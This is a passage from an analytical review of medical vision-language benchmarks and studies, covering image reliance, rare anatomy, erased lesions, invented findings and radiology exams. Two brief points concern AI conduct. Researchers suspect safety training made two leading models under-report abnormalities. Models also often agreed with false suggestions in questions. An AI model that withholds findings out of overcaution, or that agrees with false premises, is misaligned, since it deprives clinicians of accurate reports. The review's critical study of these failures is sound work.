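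NeuroQA also shows that a question can need the image and still be unanswerable from it. The best vision-language model scored 47.5% on the public test questions, below the 49.4% obtained by always giving each template's most common answer. Two clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Many of the answers come from computer measurements of brain volume or from clinical tests, which a person looking at the scan can't reproduce.

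*RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) compares anatomy and disease much better. It has 9,000 generated questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images, and the anatomy and disease questions use the same formats. Without the images, models dropped to about 25% on the four-option questions, which is chance. With them, InternVL3.5-8B scored 93.3% on anatomy and 41.8% on disease. Neither clues in the text nor a different set of images can explain a gap of that size. The wrong options might explain part of it, because those for anatomy named other regions of the body, while those for disease were plausible conditions of the same region.

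The same benchmark tests whether models can tell if an image shows any abnormality. 71.9% of the images do, so always answering yes would score 71.9% and always answering no would score 28.1%. The best model, InternVL3.5-14B, scored 74.4%, only slightly better than always answering yes. GPT-5 scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.8%. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages these two models from reporting abnormalities. That seems likely, because both picked the right disease from four options about as often as InternVL3.5-8B did. Their abnormality scores are therefore very weak evidence of whether they could detect an abnormality.

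### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A model may behave oddly when it gets no image, so a replacement image can be more informative. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used 2,548 yes/no questions, mostly about whether a finding is present. For the questions about findings that a model had answered correctly, they swapped in another patient's X-ray. One replacement had the same label for the finding, and another had the opposite label. Their main measure is

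premium = share of answers changed by the opposite-label swap − share changed by the same-label swap

A model that read the images perfectly would have a premium of 100, and one that ignored them would have a premium of 0. Gemma-4-26B had the highest premium of the five image-reading models, at 31. It changed 54% of its correct answers after the opposite-label swap and 22% after the same-label swap. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 23. Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 1 because it changed about as many answers after one swap as after the other, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 0 because it answered yes to every question.

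Accuracy alone did not show whether a model was using the image. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, scored 55.3% overall and beat both Mistral-Small-4-119B and LLaVA-Med-7B. On 452 questions for which the correct answer was always yes, it scored 91.8%, more than the models that did use the X-ray. Accuracy without the image also depends on what replaces it. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 30.5% of the questions about findings when it was given no image, but never when it was shown random noise or a photograph of a cat.

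### The five levels of DrVD-Bench

Zhou and colleagues included both altered and unaltered images in one benchmark. Physicians wrote its questions, which cover CT, MRI, ultrasound, X-ray and pathology. The first part has 4,480 questions at five levels, with one question per image. The team tested 19 models. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025.

| Level | What the questions ask | Random guessing | o3, all modalities | Corrected for guessing | o3, CT only |
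|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Image quality | Noise and artefacts | 49% | 69% | 39% | 80% |
| 1. Basic information | Modality, view, body part, stain | 29% | 86% | 80% | 94% |
| 2. Anatomy | Organ, its location, erased organs | 27% | 66% | 53% | 70% |
| 3. Lesion | Type and appearance, erased lesions | 25% | 41% | 21% | 28% |
| 4. Diagnosis | Disease | 24% | 48% | 32% | 52% |

The paper's text describes the level scores as CT results, but they are averages over all five modalities. For example, o3's anatomy scores were 70% on CT, 76% on X-rays, 46% on ultrasound, 53% on MRI and 83% on pathology, which average 66%. The error matters most for lesions, where the CT score was 13 points below the average.

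Accuracy declines as the level rises from basic information to lesions, but the consistent decline that Zhou and colleagues report does not hold at either end of the scale. After correction for guessing, o3 did worse on image quality than on anatomy, and better on diagnosis than on lesions. Twelve of the 19 models scored higher on diagnosis than on lesions. The team calls this "overdiagnosis without understanding", meaning that the models name a disease without identifying the evidence for it.

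The name is too strong, because models often scored higher on lesions than on diagnosis when the images were X-rays. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53% on lesions and 25% on diagnosis, and o3 scored 33% and 24%. If the models generally diagnosed without using the image, diagnosis scores should be higher on X-rays too. Each question also has its own image, so a model that scores 41% on lesions and 48% on diagnosis hasn't necessarily diagnosed any image whose lesion it missed.

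### Whether spotting an erased lesion means seeing a lesion

For their erasure questions, Zhou and colleagues used editing software to remove an organ or a lesion from an image, and people checked that the edit left no visible traces. On CT, o3 identified the erased lesion in 19% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16%, both below the 26% scored by guessing. On CT diagnosis, the two models scored 52% and 71%, respectively.

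In the published example, a model receives the original scan on the left and the edited one on the right, and must identify which type of lesion has disappeared. The options are lung nodule, lung cancer, pleural effusion and lung infection. The model could answer by comparing the two halves, or by identifying the lesion in the left half alone. A low score might mean that the model can't compare two pictures, that it can't identify the lesion, or that halving the space for each scan made the lesion too small. The options also mix findings with diseases, and a small cancer can look like any other nodule.

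Other results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the comparison. When asked only to name a lesion on CT, o3 scored 37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39%, well above their erasure scores. Erased organs were easier to identify on CT, perhaps because they are bigger, with o3 scoring 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 59% of the erased lesions on ultrasound. With 100 CT questions, 19% is compatible with guessing, and 16% is only slightly lower than guessing would plausibly produce.

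So the erasure score measures a skill that only partly overlaps with seeing a lesion. To test whether a diagnosis depends on the lesion, researchers could show the model the edited scan by itself and ask for the diagnosis again. A model that still answers "lung cancer" after the tumour is erased was relying on something else. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a similar test by blacking out the region a radiologist had marked. They found that models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on that region than when it didn't, so a confident answer is poor evidence that a model used the finding.

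### The same questions in three arrangements

The second part of DrVD-Bench keeps the images fixed and varies how the questions are presented. Each of its 487 images has questions on modality, organ, lesion and diagnosis, and two of the three formats also include a question on body part. In the independent format, a model gets each question separately. In the joint format, it gets four questions at once. In the multi-turn format, it gets the questions in order, along with its own earlier answers.

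| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro: independent | Multi-turn | Joint | GPT-4o: independent | Multi-turn | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 100% | 92% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Organ | 62% | 47% | 76% | 58% | 55% | 65% |
| Lesion | 51% | 38% | 61% | 45% | 45% | 54% |
| Diagnosis | 48% | 35% | 55% | 40% | 40% | 41% |

All five models in this comparison did best, or tied for best, on organ, lesion and diagnosis questions in the joint format. Zhou and colleagues think that seeing everything at once lets a model use the wider context. Another possible explanation is that the later questions reveal the earlier answers. If the lesion options include "hepatic steatosis" (fatty liver), the organ may well be the liver. The team expected this and doubled the number of options for lesion and diagnosis questions in the joint format. Organ scores still rose by 11 points on average and diagnosis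 scores by only 3, as one would expect if later questions revealed earlier answers. But the extra options made the diagnosis questions harder to guess, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

The multi-turn format gave the worst results for some models. The team attributes this to errors that carry over from one step to the next, but something else about the format must also have lowered scores, because they fell even on modality, the first question, where there is no earlier error to carry over. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 92% on that question and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 99% to 85%. An experiment that inserted correct or deliberately wrong earlier answers would separate the two effects.

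### Rare anatomy

Most people have two kidneys, so a model can answer "two" without counting them. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) uses naturally occurring rare anatomy to test whether models use the image or assume typical anatomy. Its benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, pairs 100 images of rare anatomy with 100 typical ones and asks the same 34 simple questions about both groups. The rare cases include hands with six fingers, hearts that point to the right, and horseshoe kidneys, in which the two kidneys have fused into one. A program that always gave the answer for typical anatomy would score 100% on the typical images and 0% on the rare ones.

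Across 25 models, accuracy averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. The bias rate is the share of rare-anatomy images for which a model gave the textbook answer.

| Who answered | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
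| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |

When GPT-5 was wrong about a rare image, it gave the textbook answer almost nine times out of ten. For fused kidneys, models answered "two" in 96% of cases. The students did only slightly worse on the rare images, which suggests that these images are somewhat harder to read, but not nearly hard enough to explain the models' results. Gemma 3 4B has the smallest gap between typical and rare anatomy only because it did so badly on typical anatomy.

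In the Qwen3-VL family, increasing model size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on rare anatomy from 25.0% to 25.9%. Longer reasoning changed accuracy by at most four points. Prompts warning that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most models, so part of the failure came from a bias toward typical anatomy. When "Unsure" was added as an option, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images.

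These results affect how to interpret anatomy scores from ordinary benchmarks, because nearly all the organs in them are in their usual positions. A model that answers "two" when shown a horseshoe kidney has recognised a kidney but miscounted, so the results don't show that models fail to recognise organs. Naming an organ and checking its number, side or shape appear to be separate tasks, but most benchmarks combine them into one anatomy score.

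### Wrong images and wrong words

*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model would notice if it received the wrong scan, as could happen in a hospital. Each of its 1,880 tasks shows a grid of four or nine medical images. In most tasks, one image doesn't belong, for instance because it has the wrong modality, body part or orientation. In the other 37.5%, all the images match and the correct answer is that nothing is wrong. The five task formats include multiple choice, free text and a yes/no question about a highlighted image.

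The best of 17 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, and a human expert averaged 88.4%. These averages combine the five formats with separate figures for grids with and without an outlier, so they are rough summaries, and the separate figures are more useful. GPT-4o was right on 68.0% of the grids with an outlier but only 22.7% of those without, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.9% and 2.9%. Both models usually reported an outlier whether or not there was one. The expert scored 89.4% on grids with an outlier and 95.7% on those without.

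GPT-4o named the modality correctly in at least 99% of DrVD-Bench's CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray images, so its modality score was a poor guide to whether it could find the image that didn't fit in a set. Much of the grids' difficulty seems to lie in comparing many small pictures, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.0% on four-image grids that tested anatomy and viewpoint but 50.5% on nine-image grids. The answer format also made a large difference. MedGemma 1.5 4B found the outlier 86.1% of the time when it stated the position freely, and 23.6% when it chose from a list. Khan and colleagues tested mostly small open models and cheaper commercial ones, so the leading models of 2026 may do considerably better.

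The wording of a question can also hide what a model recognises. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), models averaged 64.8% on questions that didn't match the image's modality, 51.3% on ordinary questions, 45.9% on questions that contained a false assumption, and 15.8% on questions that made a false suggestion outright. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model on both kinds of false question, scored 92.0% on the assumptions and 38.0% on the suggestions. Models showed a similar tendency to agree with ProbMed's false questions. A model that agrees with a false suggestion may well have recognised the image correctly, so such an answer is weak evidence of poor vision.

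In *Medical-Checklist*, a model is given an image with two captions and must choose the true one. A program makes the false caption by replacing one medical term in the true caption with a random term from the same category, such as "plain X-ray" with "arteriography". The benchmark has 65,464 of these pairs, and random guessing would score 50%. Two of the four models tested, MedCLIP and PMC-CLIP, scored about 50%. M3AE scored 61.8% and LLaVA-Med 54.3%, although LLaVA-Med's score excludes the 51.6% of items that it didn't answer in the required form. A version of LLaVA-Med with extra training on this task and on pathology questions scored 69.7%.

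| Category of the changed term | Closest question type | M3AE | LLaVA-Med with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic procedure | Modality | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| Body part or organ | Anatomy | 68.7% | 74.1% |
| Pathologic function | Symptom | 57.8% | 63.2% |
| Disease or syndrome | Disease | 60.5% | 70.1% |
| Therapeutic procedure | Procedure | 54.8% | Used for training |

M3AE did best on modality, as most models do on ordinary benchmarks. LLaVA-Med did slightly better on diseases than on modality after its extra training. Because the type of task is the same in every row, this difference is some evidence that the usual order of difficulty depends partly on training and on how benchmarks choose their wrong options. All four models are several years old, so the difference is weak evidence about current models.

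The benchmark also lacks a text-only baseline. Random replacements often produce nonsense, so a language model might pick the true caption because it reads better. *Medical-Checklist* dismisses this because LLaVA-Med would then have scored close to 100%. But a weak model can miss a clue that is there. Running a current language model on the captions alone would show whether the true caption can be identified without the image.

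### Finding where the failure occurs

A wrong answer can come from the image encoder, the connector or the language model. To find out which, researchers can train probes, like the small classifiers in the MedProb study, on the output of each part. Suppose a model labels an MRI slice as a CT scan. If a probe on the encoder's output identifies such slices as MRI, the encoder kept the information and a later part lost it or didn't use it. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

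In their chest X-ray study, Lotfinia and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind, with one logistic regression per finding, on the output of RAD-DINO, an image encoder for X-rays. The classifier scored 72.2% on the questions about findings, while the text-only MedGemma scored 57.5%. Its premium in the swap test was 42, compared with 31 for the best vision-language model. A very simple classifier can therefore extract more information from these X-rays than much larger models do. But none of those models uses RAD-DINO, and the classifier was trained on labelled examples of each finding, so the result doesn't show whether Gemma's or Qwen's encoder had the information.

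Replacing the encoder is another way to look for the source of a model's errors. Butsanets and colleagues fine-tuned models on their CT and MRI questions and found that starting with a medically trained encoder, MedSigLIP, worked no better than starting with a general one. A lack of medical training in the encoder therefore probably doesn't explain these models' difficulty with disease questions, although the fine-tuning may have been extensive enough to erase any initial difference.

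Mayer and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B to draw a box around each structure they had to count. The gap between typical and rare anatomy persisted. If the models had located every finger and then reported the usual number, the boxes should have been correct. But the language model also writes the box coordinates, so its bias toward the usual number could have affected them too. A probe on the encoder's output would avoid this problem.

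MedProb's probes recovered some answers about modality and organs that the models had got wrong. However, the probes used layers that already combine the image with the question, so they don't isolate the encoder. Diseases are harder to study this way because a probe trained on disease labels can succeed by detecting the scanner or the hospital, if one hospital supplied most of the cancers and another most of the healthy scans. Researchers would have to test the probe on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, and only on those that the full model misdiagnosed.

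## Doctors' judgements of model answers

An answer key shows whether a model picked the right option, but doctors can also judge free-text replies. They can check whether a finding the model describes is in the image, and score the modality, anatomy and diagnosis separately.

### GPT-4V on a week of emergency images

*Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, by Brin, Sorin and colleagues, compared GPT-4V's interpretations of 230 consecutive images from one week in an emergency room with those of senior radiologists. The journal issue is from April 2025, but the model dates from 2023, so the scores are out of date. Each row of the table covers slightly fewer than 230 images.

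| What the model had to recognise | All images | Ultrasound | CT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 100% (221 of 221) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anatomical region | 87.1% (189 of 217) | 60.9% (39 of 64) | 97.0% (98 of 101) | 100% (52 of 52) |
| Pathology | 35.2% (76 of 216) | 9.1% (6 of 66) | 36.4% (36 of 99) | 66.7% (34 of 51) |

"Pathology" here means whatever is wrong in the image, so this score doesn't separate symptom questions from disease questions.

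GPT-4V recognised every ultrasound image as ultrasound and named the right body region in 39 of them, but it identified the pathology correctly in only six. It therefore missed the pathology in at least 33 images where it had both the technique and the region right. Brin and colleagues also found that the model reported pathologies that were not there in more than 40% of cases.

All three scores come from the same images, unlike in MedBookVQA, and pathology has the lowest score within every modality, so a different mix of images can't explain the gap. The tasks still differ in difficulty because the images came from only three modalities but could show hundreds of conditions.

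### Naming the MRI sequence

Later models can often name the MRI sequence too, at least on clear images. Salbas and Buyuktoka (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences*, gave three models 130 images of healthy brains, and two radiologists jointly marked the answers. All three models got every modality and region right. GPT-4o named the sequence correctly in 97.7% of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 93.1% and Claude 4 Opus in 73.1%. Claude 4 Opus mistook all ten susceptibility-weighted images, which are sensitive to blood products, for FLAIR.

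These scores are far above those on MedRCube, where no model exceeded 40.7% on protocol. This is probably partly because Salbas and Buyuktoka chose slices that clearly showed the brain's large fluid spaces, which makes the sequence easier to identify. MedRCube drew on public datasets and offered wrong options alongside the correct answer, so the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

The prompt also made the modality question easier, because the last of its five questions began "If this image is an MRI". Only 30 of the 130 images showed contrast enhancement, so always answering "no" to the question on contrast agent would score 77%. Claude 4 Opus scored 95.4% on that question but missed six of the 30.

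Sozer, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, tested whether models that recognise the MRI sequence also do better at detecting disease. They asked three models from late 2024 to name the sequence of each of 35,711 brain slices from 500 patients and say whether the slice was abnormal. They used labels from an existing dataset instead of doctors' marks. About 80% of the slices were normal, so always answering "normal" would have been more accurate than the best model, which scored 74.5%.

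The link between naming the sequence correctly and judging the slice correctly depended on the sequence. On T1-weighted slices without contrast, the models judged the slice correctly more often when they also named the sequence correctly, with odds ratios of 1.51 for GPT-4o, 1.73 for Grok and 3.51 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On FLAIR slices, the link was reversed, with odds ratios of 0.49, 0.39 and 0.29, respectively.

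The reversal may come from the mix of healthy and diseased slices. Damaged tissue is often bright on FLAIR, which could make the sequence easier to recognise. The published scores also imply that all three models misjudged diseased slices more often than healthy ones. Together, these effects could produce a ratio below 1 even if naming the sequence never harmed a diagnosis. Sozer and colleagues would have to analyse healthy and diseased slices separately to check this. As they stand, the results are poor evidence that a model must recognise the sequence before it can detect disease.

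### Invented findings in the right body part

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates recognising an image from interpreting it. The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, on 180 images from a German university hospital, split equally among X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Two radiologists checked every answer for invented findings and, separately, for a wrong modality or body region.

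| Result | Image only | Image with patient's details |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Invented finding | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Wrong modality or region | 6.8% | 2.5% |

When the models weren't given the patient's details, 1,026 of their 1,260 answers contained an invented finding and only 86 a wrong modality or region. So at least 940 answers, about three quarters of the total, contained an invented finding but no recorded mistake about the modality or region. The 86 may be an undercount, because the prompt asked only for the most likely diagnosis, and doctors couldn't record a modality mistake in an answer that didn't mention the modality.

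Adding the patient's age, sex and complaint to the prompt more than doubled the share of correct diagnoses. That prompt also named the modality, so the fall in modality and region errors is weak evidence of better recognition. The radiologists judged 95.6% of Gemini 2.0's descriptions plausible for the diagnosis it gave, whether or not the image showed the finding. About half of its answers contained an invented finding, so a description that fits the diagnosis does little to show that the finding is in the image.

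Newer models do much better on findings. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 198 image questions from Chinese medical examinations and English teaching sources. Two radiologists marked the models' reasoning on modality, anatomy, detection of the abnormality and its location. The models scored between 99% and 100% on modality and anatomy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.4% on detection and 95.5% on location. It chose the correct option for 85.9% of the questions, compared with 71.7% for GPT-5.2.

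On at least 14 images, Gemini 3 Pro got credit for locating an abnormality but not for detecting it, which is odd because a model shouldn't be able to locate something it hasn't detected. The question text may have revealed the location, or the radiologists may have withheld credit for detection when the model reported an abnormality but misnamed it. Either way, the two scores don't cleanly separate finding an abnormality from describing it.

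### Hard cases and examination questions

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* scores only the diagnosis. The first version, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), contains 50 difficult X-rays, CT and MRI scans, each with one diagnosis that an expert could make from the image alone. Four radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 was the best of five models with 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

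*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, November 2025) reported a score of 51% for Google's new model. The comparison with trainees is doubtful because the original paper's figures for them are inconsistent. It gives trainees an overall score of 45%, but its breakdown gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average 56% when weighted by the number of cases. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro still scored below the trainees.

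The second version, with 200 cases and 16 models, also tests whether a model expresses doubt when it may be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same amount, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists and about 69% to match Claude Fable 5. When confidence was ignored, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists.

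Because RadLE grades only the diagnosis, its scores can't show whether a model missed the finding or misinterpreted it. Datta and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning and gave examples of each type of error from GPT-5's answers. In one case, GPT-5 identified a cyst in the chest but failed to place it in the right atrium of the heart. In another, it reported a raised collarbone, a sign of a dislocation at the top of the shoulder, but diagnosed a dislocation of the main shoulder joint. The first error concerns anatomy, and the second concerns inferring the disease from the finding. The paper gives no counts, so we can't tell which type of error is more common.

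Scores on examination questions are often much higher. Datta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on Case of the Day questions from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), statistically level with expert radiologists. Datta and colleagues contrast exam-style questions with the spot diagnoses in RadLE. But the RadLE team also deliberately chose difficult cases, so question format may explain only part of the gap.

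A model can often answer a question from its text alone. On 233 questions from the Japanese radiology board examination, o3 scored 72% with the images and 67% without them, according to *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*. Two radiologists also rated the legitimacy of answers from four models, judging each reply as a whole rather than separate skills.

Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology*, removed the context from 208 medical school questions on tissue slides, radiology and surgical anatomy. They labelled each question as testing recognition alone or recognition plus reasoning, a simpler division than the five question types. ChatGPT-5.1 still scored 75.5% without the context, which suggests that the low scores on RadLE reflect difficult cases more than a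 general inability to use images.

### Four types of visual error

In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, January 2026), a rehabilitation physician and a medical student compared model answers with reference captions for 40 varied medical images and reference reports for 40 chest X-rays. They sorted errors by type and graded each misunderstanding of the image as minor or severe, with severe meaning it could compromise the diagnosis.

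They also counted four types of error:

- wrong modality, such as calling a pathology slide a clinical photograph
- confused position or side, such as placing a lesion from the left lung in the right
- wrong anatomy, such as mistaking an arm for a leg
- anatomy named too broadly, such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe"

The table compares the original LLaVA-Med, an older medical model, with three versions that were trained further. One was fine-tuned on correct answers. Another used preference training, which teaches a model to favour a good answer over a bad one. The third used MMedPO, a variant of preference training that also uses images with the relevant region obscured.

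| Version and task | Minor | Severe | Wrong modality | Position or side | Wrong anatomy | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, captions | 7.5% | 82.5% | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, captions | 15% | 85% | 11 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Preference-trained, captions | 30% | 50% | 5 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| MMedPO, captions | 17.5% | 67.5% | 9 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Original, chest reports | 15% | 82.5% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
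| Fine-tuned, chest reports | 17.5% | 77.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Preference-trained, chest reports | 35% | 57.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| MMedPO, chest reports | 35% | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The types of error depended heavily on the images. In the captions, which covered many kinds of image, the most common errors were naming the wrong modality and naming the wrong anatomy. Neither occurred in the chest reports, where nearly all the counted errors were naming the anatomy too broadly. The severity grades apply to whole answers, so they don't show which type of error was the most dangerous.

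The four error types also don't cover most of the misunderstandings. The original model misunderstood 75 of the 80 images, but the raters counted only 34 errors of these types, so at least 41 answers must have contained some other misunderstanding, probably about the abnormality itself.

Kim and colleagues then built training pairs around the four types. For example, GPT-4o changed "right" to "left" in a correct answer and kept the rest, and the model being trained learned to prefer the original. They measured the effect on three question-answering benchmarks, with the questions sorted by keyword.

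| Questions related to | Number | Original model | Best other training method | Best targeted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong modality | 557 | 49.8% | 63.6% | 69.4% |
| Position or side | 522 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Wrong anatomy | 6,233 | 40.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Anatomy too broad | 813 | 10.0% | 14.9% | 20.9% |

Targeted training raised accuracy in all four groups and beat every other method, although most answers about position and specific anatomy were still wrong. These scores come from answer keys, and the two raters didn't grade the newly trained models, so there is no direct evidence that severe errors became rarer. The anatomy group contains about three quarters of the questions because its keywords include common words such as "lung" and "skin".

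Kim and colleagues also trained each model on all four error types together, so the gains don't show whether each remedy helps only its own type of question.

### Few readers and selected images

RadLE has only 50 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score of 30% runs from 20% to 42%. Four radiologists are also too few to show how much radiologists differ from one another. Joint marking hides disagreement between markers. Kim and colleagues measured agreement and found a kappa of about 0.9, but on only 30 answers.

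The choice of images raises some scores and lowers others. The MRI sequence test was easier because it used healthy brains and clear slices. Von der Stück and colleagues used the single image that best showed each problem, so the models didn't have to search a full scan. RadLE favours difficult cases by design. Among the studies that scored the skills separately, only Brin and colleagues used consecutive images, and they tested the oldest model. None of these scores is a good estimate of how a current model would do in an ordinary hospital, but comparisons between skills on the same images are more trustworthy.

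Models also change faster than journals publish. Liu and colleagues tested four of their five models between December 2025 and January 2026, and the paper appeared in November. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1% in August 2025, but Claude Fable 5 led the main RadLE ranking in 2026.

### Whether doctors want modality questions

The 2025 scoping review *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* covers 68 studies and classifies nearly 60% of the question-answer pairs in existing datasets as non-diagnostic. Its team also surveyed 50 clinicians, 40 in India and 10 in Thailand. The review reports that basic questions about modality, size, colour or the presence of an organ were considered trivial by 78.7% and clinically applicable by 8.5%.

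The questionnaire supports a weaker conclusion. Respondents could choose whether such questions had educational relevance, clinical relevance or both, but "trivial" was not an option. The examples given, whether an abnormality is a fracture and how large a tumour is, are not about modality or organs. The percentages also fit 47 respondents better than 50, and only about 15 respondents were radiologists.

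The survey shows only roughly what clinicians would ask, because they didn't write questions of their own. As the most relevant feature of such a system, they most often chose diagnostic suggestions (21.7%), followed by image interpretation (17.4%). 68.1% thought yes/no questions such as "Is this a fracture?" were better suited to a dialogue, and 17% called them clinically relevant. Most also wanted models to use several views and outside medical knowledge. The review recommends more questions about abnormalities, possible diagnoses and treatment.

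The file's metadata already gives the modality and organ, so the best reason to ask a model about them is to test it. Salbas and Buyuktoka argue that a model that can't recognise the basic structure of an image can't be expected to analyse complex cases reliably. The questions can also be useful when the metadata is missing, such as when a patient uploads a screenshot to a chatbot, or when it belongs to a different scan, the kind of mix-up that MedObvious simulates.

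Hospital software could ask the model for the modality and body part of every image, compare the answers with the image's metadata, and alert a doctor if they didn't match. A mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the rest of the reply, but a match would be little evidence that the rest was correct. Based on the modality and region errors recorded in the German study, this check would have flagged at most 86 of the 1,026 answers with invented findings.
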